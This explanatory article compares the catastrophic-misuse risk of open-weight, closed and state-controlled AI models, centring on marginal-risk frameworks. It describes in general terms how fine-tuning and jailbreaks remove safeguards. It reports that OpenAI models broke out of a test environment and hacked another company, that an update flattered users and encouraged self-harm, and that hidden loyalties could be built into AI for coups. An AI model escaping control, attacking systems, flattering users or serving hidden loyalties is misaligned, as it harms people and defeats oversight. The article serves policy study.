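# Open-weight AI models and catastrophic misuse: how the risk compares with closed and state-controlled systems

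## What open-weight, closed and state-controlled systems are

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. Anyone can download the model, run it and alter it without the developer's help. People can use a closed model only through an interface that its developer controls, such as a chat app or an API (a channel through which other software sends the model requests). A state-controlled system is one that a government or military builds, commissions or runs, whatever the licence of its weights.

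Researchers and governments compare these three kinds of system because any of them might help somebody carry out a biological attack or a very damaging cyberattack. Open-weight models are a particular concern because nobody can supervise or recall all the copies. They also bring large benefits, and the alternatives have their own dangers, since a company can guard its model badly and a state can use a model against its enemies or its own population. How the risks compare depends a good deal on what a person can do with a set of weights and what the developer can still do about it.

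### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts. The training produces the model's weights, which are stored as files. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of six open models, lists sizes from 2.2 gigabytes, about the size of a film, to 758 gigabytes.

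People often call open-weight models "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and training code, and some carry restrictive licences, as Meta's Llama models do. K2-Horizon is an exception, because its developers also published 21.6 terabytes of training data and the code for each step. The difference between open-weight and fully open-source models matters less for misuse than for science. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that access to the weights is the key to repurposing a model, and that developers often have little power to enforce a licence.

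Openness is also a matter of degree. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access. People usually call the four most restrictive levels closed: no outside access, chat applications, API access, and API access that lets customers retrain the model on the developer's servers. At the other three, the public can download the weights, and the levels differ in the data, code and conditions that come with them.

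Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen data to change its behaviour. It takes far less data and computing power than training from scratch. Much of it is harmless, as when developers adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical note-taking. But fine-tuning can also weaken or remove safeguards, the measures meant to stop harmful use.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a pathogen, and this safeguard is part of the weights. They also add safeguards outside the model, including filters that check requests and answers, monitoring, and account bans. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run them without the filters, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls trivial to disable. Removing trained refusals takes a little more work. *Frontier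 Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training. The framework, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own weights, adds that an attacker can prompt the model to write those examples. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They think enough fine-tuning will defeat any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make the process burdensome.

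The safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. Users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals, and Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still succeed at a high rate. Fine-tuning through an API can also override safeguards. The aftermath differs from that of open-weight models because the developer of a closed model still controls it.

### What a developer can do after release

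A company that hosts its own model can watch for suspicious activity, limit how much people use it, investigate abuse, revoke access, improve the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer loses all of them over a downloaded copy.

| Action | Closed model | Downloaded open-weight copy | State-controlled system |
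|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | The developer can see requests | The developer sees nothing | The state can watch its own users; a supplier can do so only if it hosts the model |
| Filter requests and answers | The developer's filters apply to every user | The developer can supply filters, and the user can switch them off | The state chooses the filters, or agrees them with a supplier |
| Ban users | The developer closes the account | There is no account to close | The state decides who has access |
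| Patch faults | One update reaches everyone | Each holder decides whether to install it | Whoever hosts the model decides |
| Withdraw the model | The developer ends the service | Existing copies go on working | A supplier can end a service it hosts; otherwise the state decides |

With a state-controlled system, the party that sets the safeguards may be the one outsiders are worried about. For example, a military can monitor its own model closely, but that doesn't protect anyone from the military itself.

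OpenAI has released both closed and open-weight models. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. If a similar fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, which the company published as open weights that August, it could have issued a corrected model but could not have removed the faulty one from other people's machines. Casper and colleagues report over 3 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month.

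Releasing a model's weights is therefore irreversible, whereas a company with a closed model can open it at any time, as Tse and colleagues note. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but someone more determined can look for a copy that another user has saved or posted elsewhere. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that a rushed American ban on Chinese models would fail because the weights are already on people's servers.

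The important decisions therefore come before a developer publishes the weights, and some developers now release models in stages. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government testing institutes. In the meantime, Kimi K3 was in effect a closed model. Z.AI also released GLM-5.3 in stages. It gave vetted security partners access first, then opened the model more widely and through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

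The permanence of open weights also has benefits. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists privacy and stable access among the advantages of running a model locally. A hospital, for example, can keep patient records in the building, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model it relies on. Researchers can also examine the weights directly, and security teams can adapt a model to defend their own networks.

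### The cost of running a large model

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but not everyone can run one. Solaiman and colleagues call a model available if its developer has released it, and accessible if people have the means to use it.

The largest models need a lot of hardware to run. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters (here, the same as weights), according to its model card. The cloud company Hyperstack downloaded the files and measured 1,561 gigabytes. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a program for running models, recommends eight NVIDIA B300 chips or eight AMD MI355X chips. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues put the cost of the eight chips needed for DeepSeek v3, a much smaller model, at about $256,000, excluding servers and electricity.

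Many groups that could never buy the machines needed to run Kimi K3 can rent them. Hyperstack lists a price of $64 an hour, or roughly $1,500 a day, to serve the model on 32 older NVIDIA H100 chips, though the customer still needs the skill to set everything up. Vendors also compete for this business. Google Cloud announced support for Kimi K3 from its first day, while conceding that serving a model of that size is "an operational challenge". *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) explains that open weights tie the price of using a model to the cost of renting chips, because no single vendor can set that price.

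Some of these companies run the model for their customers, and they can filter requests and close accounts much as the developer of a closed model does. But if one host turns a user away, the user can try another, or rent chips and run the model privately. Companies that host the model or rent out chips may therefore notice misuse, but none of them can end it.

Tse and colleagues conclude that the added danger from open weights at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. This seems right for fine-tuning but less so for use. As they acknowledge, only one capable team needs to remove the safeguards. That team can then publish the altered version, so others don't have to remove the safeguards themselves.

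Small models need little or no special hardware. DeepSeek produced several by distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another to pass on part of its ability. One of them, with 8 billion parameters, runs on a personal computer. Small models are generally weaker than large ones of the same generation, so the most capable models tend to need the most hardware. The best open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones, and the capability lag is the time an open-weight model takes to match the performance a closed model has reached. During that lag, a would-be attacker who wants that level of performance has to get it through a company that can refuse access.

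### Where the categories overlap

A model can belong to more than one category, because different people can hold different copies of it. A military can download open weights like anybody else. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people in China put Meta's models to military use, although Meta's licence forbade it. A defence ministry can also buy access to a company's closed model. The company then keeps some of its powers, depending on the contract and on whose computers run the model.

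A company under an authoritarian government can publish its models' weights, as Moonshot AI and Z.AI do in China. Özcan and colleagues report that Chinese rules from 2023 apply to open and closed models alike and mostly cover matters such as content control and user rights. The Chinese government can pressure a developer before a release, but afterwards it has no more technical control than the developer does over a copy on a server in Brazil.

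Thieves could also steal a closed model's weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A thief would have the model's abilities without the filters and monitoring around it. If the thief worked for a government, the stolen copy would become a state-controlled system.

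Because these categories overlap, a harm can easily be counted twice or put under the wrong heading. If an army fine-tunes a downloaded model and uses it in an attack, the system is state-controlled, but the open release helped make the attack possible. How much it helped is a question of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models, tools and information already allow.

### Catastrophic misuse and who might attempt it

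Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass death or very large damage. The usual examples are cyberattacks and biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. There is no agreed threshold in deaths or dollars. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes companies as testing for harms that could cause "mass casualties or large-scale financial damages".

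The word "deliberate" excludes malfunctions and accidents from the definition. Bengio and colleagues separate malicious use from malfunctions, which include loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control. In July 2026, OpenAI's systems broke out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. This looked like a cyberattack, but OpenAI blamed its models and not a human attacker, so the incident was not misuse. Accidents include a developer weakening a model's safeguards through well-meant fine-tuning, or a military's software picking the wrong target by mistake, even if many people die.

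Control over the weights affects misuse most directly, because it determines whether anyone can stop a dangerous person from using a model. Its effect on loss of control is less clear. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. This lack of evidence is a weak reason to treat the two as equal, especially since one of the organisations behind the framework publishes open weights. It is still a fair reason to compare open-weight, closed and state-controlled systems mainly on misuse.

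The people who might attempt catastrophic misuse range from one angry individual to a government. Zhang sorts them partly by organisation. An individual or a cluster of up to four people has to do everything alone. Informal groups have up to about a dozen members, and groups with defined roles have up to about thirty. Larger organisations have a central command and can recover from failures, and institutions of a hundred people or more can pursue several lines of research at once. Criminal organisations can fall almost anywhere on this scale. Zhang puts the Conti group's ransomware campaigns in the range of $1 million to $10 million. States and large companies are at the top of the scale, with their own staff, laboratories and computing power.

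Money may be the tighter limit for small groups. Zhang draws on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. At Hyperstack's price, $50,000 would rent the machines for Kimi K3 for about a month, leaving nothing for the attack. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on making the nerve agent sarin. Most of the European plotters could hardly have afforded a private copy of a very large model, though Aum could have paid for one easily.

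Skill matters as well as money. Uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with a model than without it, varies with what the person already knows. An expert may need only marginal help, as Zhang explains, while a novice may depend on the model for steps that experts find routine. A state weapons programme with its own scientists might therefore gain less from a public model than a lone graduate would, though the programme could do far more with what it gained.

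Developers disagree about which of these people they are guarding against. Zhang compared the published safety policies of twelve companies. For weapons of mass destruction, Amazon considers "a non-subject matter expert". Magic, a smaller AI developer, considers a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million of computing power on an attack against critical infrastructure. Other policies do not describe an attacker. DeepSeek and MiniMax, both major open-weight developers, have disclosed very little about whom they are guarding against, although they cannot cut off an attacker who has downloaded their models.

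## How marginal risk is defined and calculated

Analysts who compare open-weight, closed and state-controlled systems distinguish absolute risk from marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total risk from a source, regardless of what would have happened without a given release. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to the baseline, meaning the situation without that release. State programmes can pose a large absolute risk even if a new open-weight model adds very little to it.

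Marginal risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain that catastrophes are too rare and too dependent on circumstances for their absolute risk to be quantified well. Comparisons can still be meaningful when the absolute risk is unknown, and regulators outside AI also use them. For example, the GAMAB principle in European transport regulation, from the French for "globally at least as good", forbids a new system from being more dangerous than the state of the art.

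### The framework of Kapoor and colleagues

A group of academics led by Rishi Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor brought the idea of marginal risk into the debate over open models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, describes an early policy brief in which the group urged people to judge open models against closed models or older technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues then turned this advice into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Several of that paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

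They borrowed from threat modelling, the way computer security teams reason about attackers. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and goes through six steps:

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, describes how somebody would carry it out, and says who that is and what resources they have.
2. Assess the existing risk without open models. Criminals sent phishing emails long before they could download a language model, for example.
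3. Assess the existing defences. These can be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as laws against distributing child abuse images.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia only duplicates a risk, and a spam filter may stop a phishing email whoever or whatever wrote it. Other uses are new, or would overwhelm the police.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk. Defences change in response to attacks, and open models can help to build them.
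6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and how quickly attackers will adapt.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six of them incomplete. The biosecurity study, for example, did not assess the existing risk and had no evidence of marginal risk. None of the six could show by itself that open models had made the world more dangerous, though Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that being incomplete didn't make the studies wrong. People had been answering different parts of the question, which helps explain why the argument had been so bitter.

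They then applied the method to two kinds of misuse. For software that automatically finds security flaws, they judged the marginal risk low because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use the same ones to find and fix flaws first, and the developer of a closed model would struggle to tell a criminal from a security engineer. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged it considerable. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but an open model fine-tuned on one person's photographs made it much easier for non-experts, and many of these models ran on a phone or laptop.

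The low rating for security flaws applies to the models of early 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading open release. It also depends on two assumptions that Kapoor and colleagues stated: defenders would keep their better access to the best tools, and the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Both assumptions need rechecking for the far stronger models of 2026, so the rating should not be carried over to them, though the method has held up better.

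They also didn't offer it as a rule for deciding whether to release a model. It provides no way to weigh a release's benefits against its risks, and it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### The NTIA report

The American government took up the idea within months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for a report on powerful models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, prepared the report. It received 332 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024.

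NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It had to be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models. And it had to come from future models, beyond those whose weights were already public, because a restriction can do little about weights that people already have. NTIA considered the third condition most relevant to policies that would restrict weights.

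Together these conditions are hard to meet, because the risk from a new release has to exceed the risk from every alternative. If attackers can already get the same help from an older open model, or from a closed model with weak safeguards, the new release adds no marginal risk under this definition.

NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but also did not show that restrictions would never be appropriate. It judged that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with biological or chemical weapons than information on the internet did. An attacker would also still need the expertise and equipment to make the agent. It was unclear how much harder it would be to jailbreak a closed model than to alter an open one. NTIA noted that less skilled attackers had been gaining access to powerful cyberattack tools for years, and thought open models might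 only continue the trend.

Timing is also a problem because researchers mostly study models that are already out. Their results can provide a baseline but reveal little about the next release. NTIA warned that the evidence for restricting a model might arrive only after somebody had released it. It proposed that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them. In its *Recommendations* chapter, NTIA suggests using closed models as an early warning of what open ones will do later, and calls the time between the two the "policymaking runway".

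NTIA argued that an immediate ban would also have cut off the research needed to judge the risk. This is a reasonable case for waiting, but only if someone monitors the risks in the meantime, and NTIA conceded that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of them.

NTIA also said that the purpose of assessing marginal risk was to stop regulators from treating open models more strictly than other systems with a similar balance of benefits and risks. It said that the existence of unsafe models did not make it wise to release another that was equally unsafe.

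### Use by companies and researchers since 2024

The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), the previous edition of the report by Bengio and colleagues, described a "high-level consensus" that people should evaluate openness by its marginal risk. Under its definition, a release could decrease a risk as well as increase it, which might happen if defenders gained more from the model than attackers did.

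Companies then began to apply the idea to their own safeguards. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025, and found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Meta's test is whether a threat scenario would be impossible without "this particular model".

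NTIA used marginal risk to decide whether open models should have special rules, whereas these clauses can excuse a company from precautions it would otherwise take. Williams and colleagues write that a regulator would hardly let an airline lower its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it gave extra weight to comparisons with existing models because it could do so little once the model was released, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains. In their 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to decide how much scrutiny a release needs. A model that exceeds the best closed models gets the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one at the same level gets standardised tests, and one well below gets lighter scrutiny.

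The lighter treatment could be a mistake if the best closed models were very dangerous, because an open model far behind them might still be able to help with an attack, and it would lack their filters and monitoring. The framework partly covers this case with "red lines", levels of danger at which a developer suspends a release regardless of how the model compares with others. Tse and colleagues also admit that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with any baseline.

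### The formula and a worked example

Marginal risk can be written as a calculation. For each kind of actor, multiply the number who try in a year (*N*) by the chance that each succeeds (*p*) and by the harm if one does (*D*). Adding up the results gives the expected harm for the year:

Expected harm = Σ (*N* × *p* × *D*)

Marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

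Two related papers from December 2025 follow much the same procedure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* explains how to estimate what each quantity in a scenario would be without language models, using historical rates, past cases and expert opinion, and then estimate what the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies this approach to separate combinations of attacker, target and method, including phishing by low-skilled attackers and ransomware against small companies. It defines marginal risk as the risk added when every attacker makes full use of AI. That is a good measure of what AI as a whole might add, but it would greatly overstate the effect of releasing one open model when many models already exist.

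The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 groups try to start a pandemic each year, and a success would kill 10 million people. The release of a certain open-weight model raises each group's chance of succeeding from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. Ten state programmes each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the same harm in a given year. The release raises the states' chance by only 5%, because they already have most of what they need.

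| Illustrative example | Expected deaths a year without the release | Expected deaths a year with the release | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 groups | 10,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| 10 state programmes | 100,000 | 105,000 | 5,000 |
| Both | 110,000 | 205,000 | 95,000 |

The state programmes have the higher absolute risk in both cases, but nearly all the marginal risk comes from the groups. The totals show which actors are most dangerous, but the last column is the relevant one for deciding whether to publish the model.

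The increase of 90,000 expected deaths per year is an average. In most years nobody dies, but the yearly chance that one of the groups kills 10 million people rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100.

The result depends heavily on the number of groups. With 5 groups instead of 100, the release adds only 4,500 expected deaths a year through the groups, fewer than the 5,000 it adds through the states, even though the model is exactly as helpful as before. Each group accounts for 900 added deaths a year, so the groups add more than the states only if there are six or more of them. A laboratory test of the model could not show whether there are that many.

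Percentage increases can also mislead. The release makes each group ten times as likely to succeed and each state only 5% more likely, but with 5 groups, the states still account for more of the added deaths. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Marginal risk also depends on how soon another developer would publish an equally capable open model. If that would happen six months later anyway, the first release adds only half a year of harm, or 47,500 expected deaths in total, because after that the risk is the same with or without it. The relevant delay is the wait for the next equally capable open model, not the capability lag between closed and open models. This calculation also assumes that the first release doesn't affect the second developer's plans. If the second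 developer learned from the published weights or hurried to compete, the first release would bring the later model forward and so add more harm than calculated.

For simplicity, the example changes only the chance of success. A release could also encourage more people to try or help them design something deadlier, either of which would raise the figure. Better defences would lower it. For instance, if hospitals and laboratories used the same model to detect outbreaks sooner, successful attacks would do less harm, including those by state programmes.

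### How the baseline changes the answer

So far, each group without the new model has had a 1 in 100,000 chance, roughly what it might manage with web search and its own skill. The marginal risk changes if the groups have other alternatives. The next table shows this for the same 100 groups, leaving out the states. The new model still gives each group a 1 in 10,000 chance, or 10 in 100,000. The closed models are as capable as the new release, and a group blocked by their safeguards has only web search to fall back on.

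| Baseline (illustrative) | Each group's chance without the release | Expected deaths a year added by the release |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 1 in 100,000 | 90,000 |
| A slightly weaker open-weight model | 8 in 100,000 | 20,000 |
| A closed model whose safeguards always work | 1 in 100,000 | 90,000 |
| A closed model whose safeguards fail against half the groups | 5.5 in 100,000 on average | 45,000 |
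| A closed model whose safeguards always fail | 10 in 100,000 | 0 |

The same release can add anywhere from no deaths to 90,000 depending on the baseline, so an estimate of marginal risk means little without one. Some authors state theirs. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates deaths from open models relative to a world with no such open models, where closed models have high-quality safeguards. His figure therefore includes deaths from nearly all the help an open model could give. Someone who expected closed models to let through the same help would get a lower number, even if they agreed with him about the open model.

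Studies of weapons uplift have traditionally compared AI with web search, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This comparison shows what AI adds to older technology, but it cannot isolate the effect of one more release when attackers already have other models. To measure that effect, the paper suggests comparing the new model with those already available.

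An existing open model reduces the marginal risk of releasing a new one, though perhaps not to zero. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for a second dangerous model of equal ability to add no risk. Attackers must know that the first model can help them, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. The other two are also doubtful, because a would-be attacker may know only the famous models, and someone used to a chat app may find it hard to set up an open model.

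The closed-model rows depend on how well safeguards work in practice. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that a closed release is safe, since researchers had already shown that safeguards on API access could fail. Bengio and colleagues found that jailbreaks still work fairly often, so the row that assumes safeguards always work overstates the protection they give. The row that assumes they always fail understates it, because the developer may still notice a user who gets past the refusals and close the account. The true figure must lie between the two, and it will change as safeguards improve or people find new ways around them.

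Real attackers can use whichever of these tools helps them most, so the baseline at any moment is the best tool within their reach. This baseline rises over time. Once anyone can download a model as capable as Kimi K3, a later model of the same ability is measured against a much higher baseline than Kimi K3 was.

### Many releases that each add a little

The main objection to marginal risk is that the baseline rises with each release, so increases small enough to be allowed can add up to a large one. Suppose regulators in the example allowed any release that added no more than 10,000 expected deaths a year. A model that raised each group's chance from 1 to 10 in 100,000 would add 90,000 and fail. But nine successive releases that each raised the chance by 1 in 100,000 would each add 10,000 and pass, though together they would also add 90,000.

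Many people have made a version of this objection. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can compound into a substantial total even if each release looks acceptable. The *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* call it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release against the last. Williams and colleagues compare the process to a frog failing to notice that its water is slowly heating up, and report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep". The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* argues that increases also accumulate across companies, so that if ten of them each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%.

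That last calculation doesn't always hold. A commenter on the post replied that several developers may each be able to cause the same disaster, in which case another developer adds little risk. In the commenter's example, each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and adding a third developer raises the chance of disaster by only 2.88 percentage points. The author partly agreed, but noted that simple addition works better when the risks are small.

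The exchange was about AI systems escaping control. With misuse, attackers mostly need one good model, so ten equally capable open models don't create ten times the risk of one. The total risk grows when a release lets attackers do something they could not do before, or brings in people who could not use the earlier models. The danger therefore comes more from improvements in the best open models than from the number of models. Developers produce such improvements when they each release something slightly better than their rivals' latest model.

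One remedy is to keep a second, fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available, with a "pre-AI" one, such as the technology of 2023. In the example, the second of the nine small releases would already show 20,000 added deaths against the fixed baseline and would fail. The paper found that company policies were inconsistent about which baseline they meant. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers still use a mixture of baselines, and that shifting baselines may hide a rise in absolute risk. Tse and colleagues propose a looser remedy, in which developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. This would help only if the review could lead to a release being refused, and their framework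 leaves the review to the developers who want to publish.

Supporters of openness reply that the total depends on more than models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* says others can also reduce the harm, including security companies that fix software flaws and suppliers that control dangerous materials. If these defences improved as fast as the models did, nine releases might add nothing overall. This is possible, and Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to consider it in their fifth step. But the defences have to exist first. A developer can't count DNA screening that a supplier has not yet adopted, and a published model will remain available even if the supplier never adopts it.

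The other common defence of a release is that somebody else would publish a similar model anyway. If so, one company's refusal would achieve little, but the total risk can grow when every company reasons this way. Suppose two developers publish equally capable models on the same day. Each can correctly say that its release adds nothing, because the other will supply the same help, yet together they add 90,000 expected deaths a year through the groups. Under Meta's test, neither model would count as critical, since the attack could happen with the other one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count their competitors' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

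Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of someone who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that its own carelessness made no difference, but courts in some places would hold all five operators liable.

The best baseline therefore depends on who is making the decision. A company has to take its rivals' releases largely as given. The right figure for a government that can set one rule for both developers is the full 90,000, because it can prevent both releases. If one developer is abroad and the government can't regulate it, the government is in much the same position as the company, unless it can reach an agreement with the other country.

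## Why analysts rank the three sources of risk differently

Analysts who agree on how to calculate marginal risk can still disagree about whether open-weight, closed or state-controlled systems are the most dangerous. Some worry most about the number of people who can use a published model, and others about the few who might control a model that nobody else has. They also disagree about whether open release helps attackers more than defenders, and whether it makes future AI easier or harder to control.

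### The danger of wide access

The best-known argument for fearing wide access is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is about technology in general and doesn't discuss open-weight models. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In reality, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. He thinks that if bombs had been easy to make, many cities would have been destroyed, even though hardly anyone wants to destroy a city.

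The risk of catastrophic misuse rises with the number of people capable of it. Suppose one person in a million is willing to make a bomb and use it. If 1,000 people know how to make one, there is only about a 0.1% chance that any of them is willing. If 5 million know how, the chance is over 99%, and about five of them are likely to be willing.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means at least 15% of the world's population dying, or world economic output falling by more than half for over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and there is no reliable way to solve global problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic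 residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly as a result. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question.

How much harm a single successful attack can do also matters. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. This is why people who fear wide access tend to worry most about biology.

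Threats of punishment don't deter people who accept their own destruction, and no developer can cut them off from a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. A state usually has territory and leaders to protect, so other states can threaten it. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should provide DNA synthesis as a service, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Closed AI developers similarly provide access to their models without releasing the weights.

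All this assumes that a model would enable the people who want to commit mass killings to do so before defences improved. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson questioned the claim, made by many people in technology, that small groups could do more and more damage. He had yet to see data showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked at the lethality of weapons through history and found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks small groups have already become much more dangerous, but a weaker one to Bostrom, who is concerned about a future invention that breaks with the past.

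The blogger Scott Alexander gives a different reply in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026). He points out that most bioterrorists are incompetent, and that the median attack in Wikipedia's list of non-state incidents killed nobody. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. A small attack would therefore come first, and governments would panic and ban open models. He admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attempted attack between those two points.

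A ban would not remove copies that people had already downloaded, so Alexander's plan works only if the models available at the time of the first attack are still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

Analysts also disagree about how many people would be willing to attack. A commenter on Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, recalled that the security expert Bruce Schneier had once run a contest for cheap and very damaging terrorist plots. People sent in plenty of ideas, yet terrorists don't seem to maximise damage. Greenblatt agreed that the shortage of potential bioterrorists reduces the risk substantially, but he wasn't confident that nobody even slightly competent would try. An early AI-assisted attack might also inspire imitators, as mass shootings have. Bostrom notes that at least two groups, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, have sought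 nuclear and biological weapons.

Bostrom writes that civilisation would need real-time surveillance of the whole world to be protected against every invention of this kind. Whoever ran such a system would have extraordinary power over everyone else. Bostrom says almost nothing in his paper about the drawbacks, which he considers well known, and Hanson objected to the omission.

### The danger of concentrated control

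*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a few people could use AI to seize power over a country. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of others, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, a leader would need far fewer human supporters.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. The head of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that a military or government later adopts. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks better than anyone else could. Company executives, elected leaders and dictators could all attempt these things, so the danger comes from both closed and state-controlled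 systems.

Bostrom's paper also covers powerful actors. In another example, a new technology makes it easy to find submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Each side then fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack, so each has a reason to attack first. Two ordinary governments could cause a disaster this way, without an apocalyptic residual. The vulnerable world argument therefore doesn't show by itself that wide access is worse than concentrated control.

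Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons, but objects to centralising access because it lets a handful of private companies decide who can work at the frontier and what research is allowed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also lists a lower chance of concentrated power as a benefit of open models. Alexander is neutral on whether to restrict them, but says that only open weights let users truly own an AI. Such ownership could matter a great deal to an opposition party or a newspaper in a country where the suppliers of closed models cooperate with the government.

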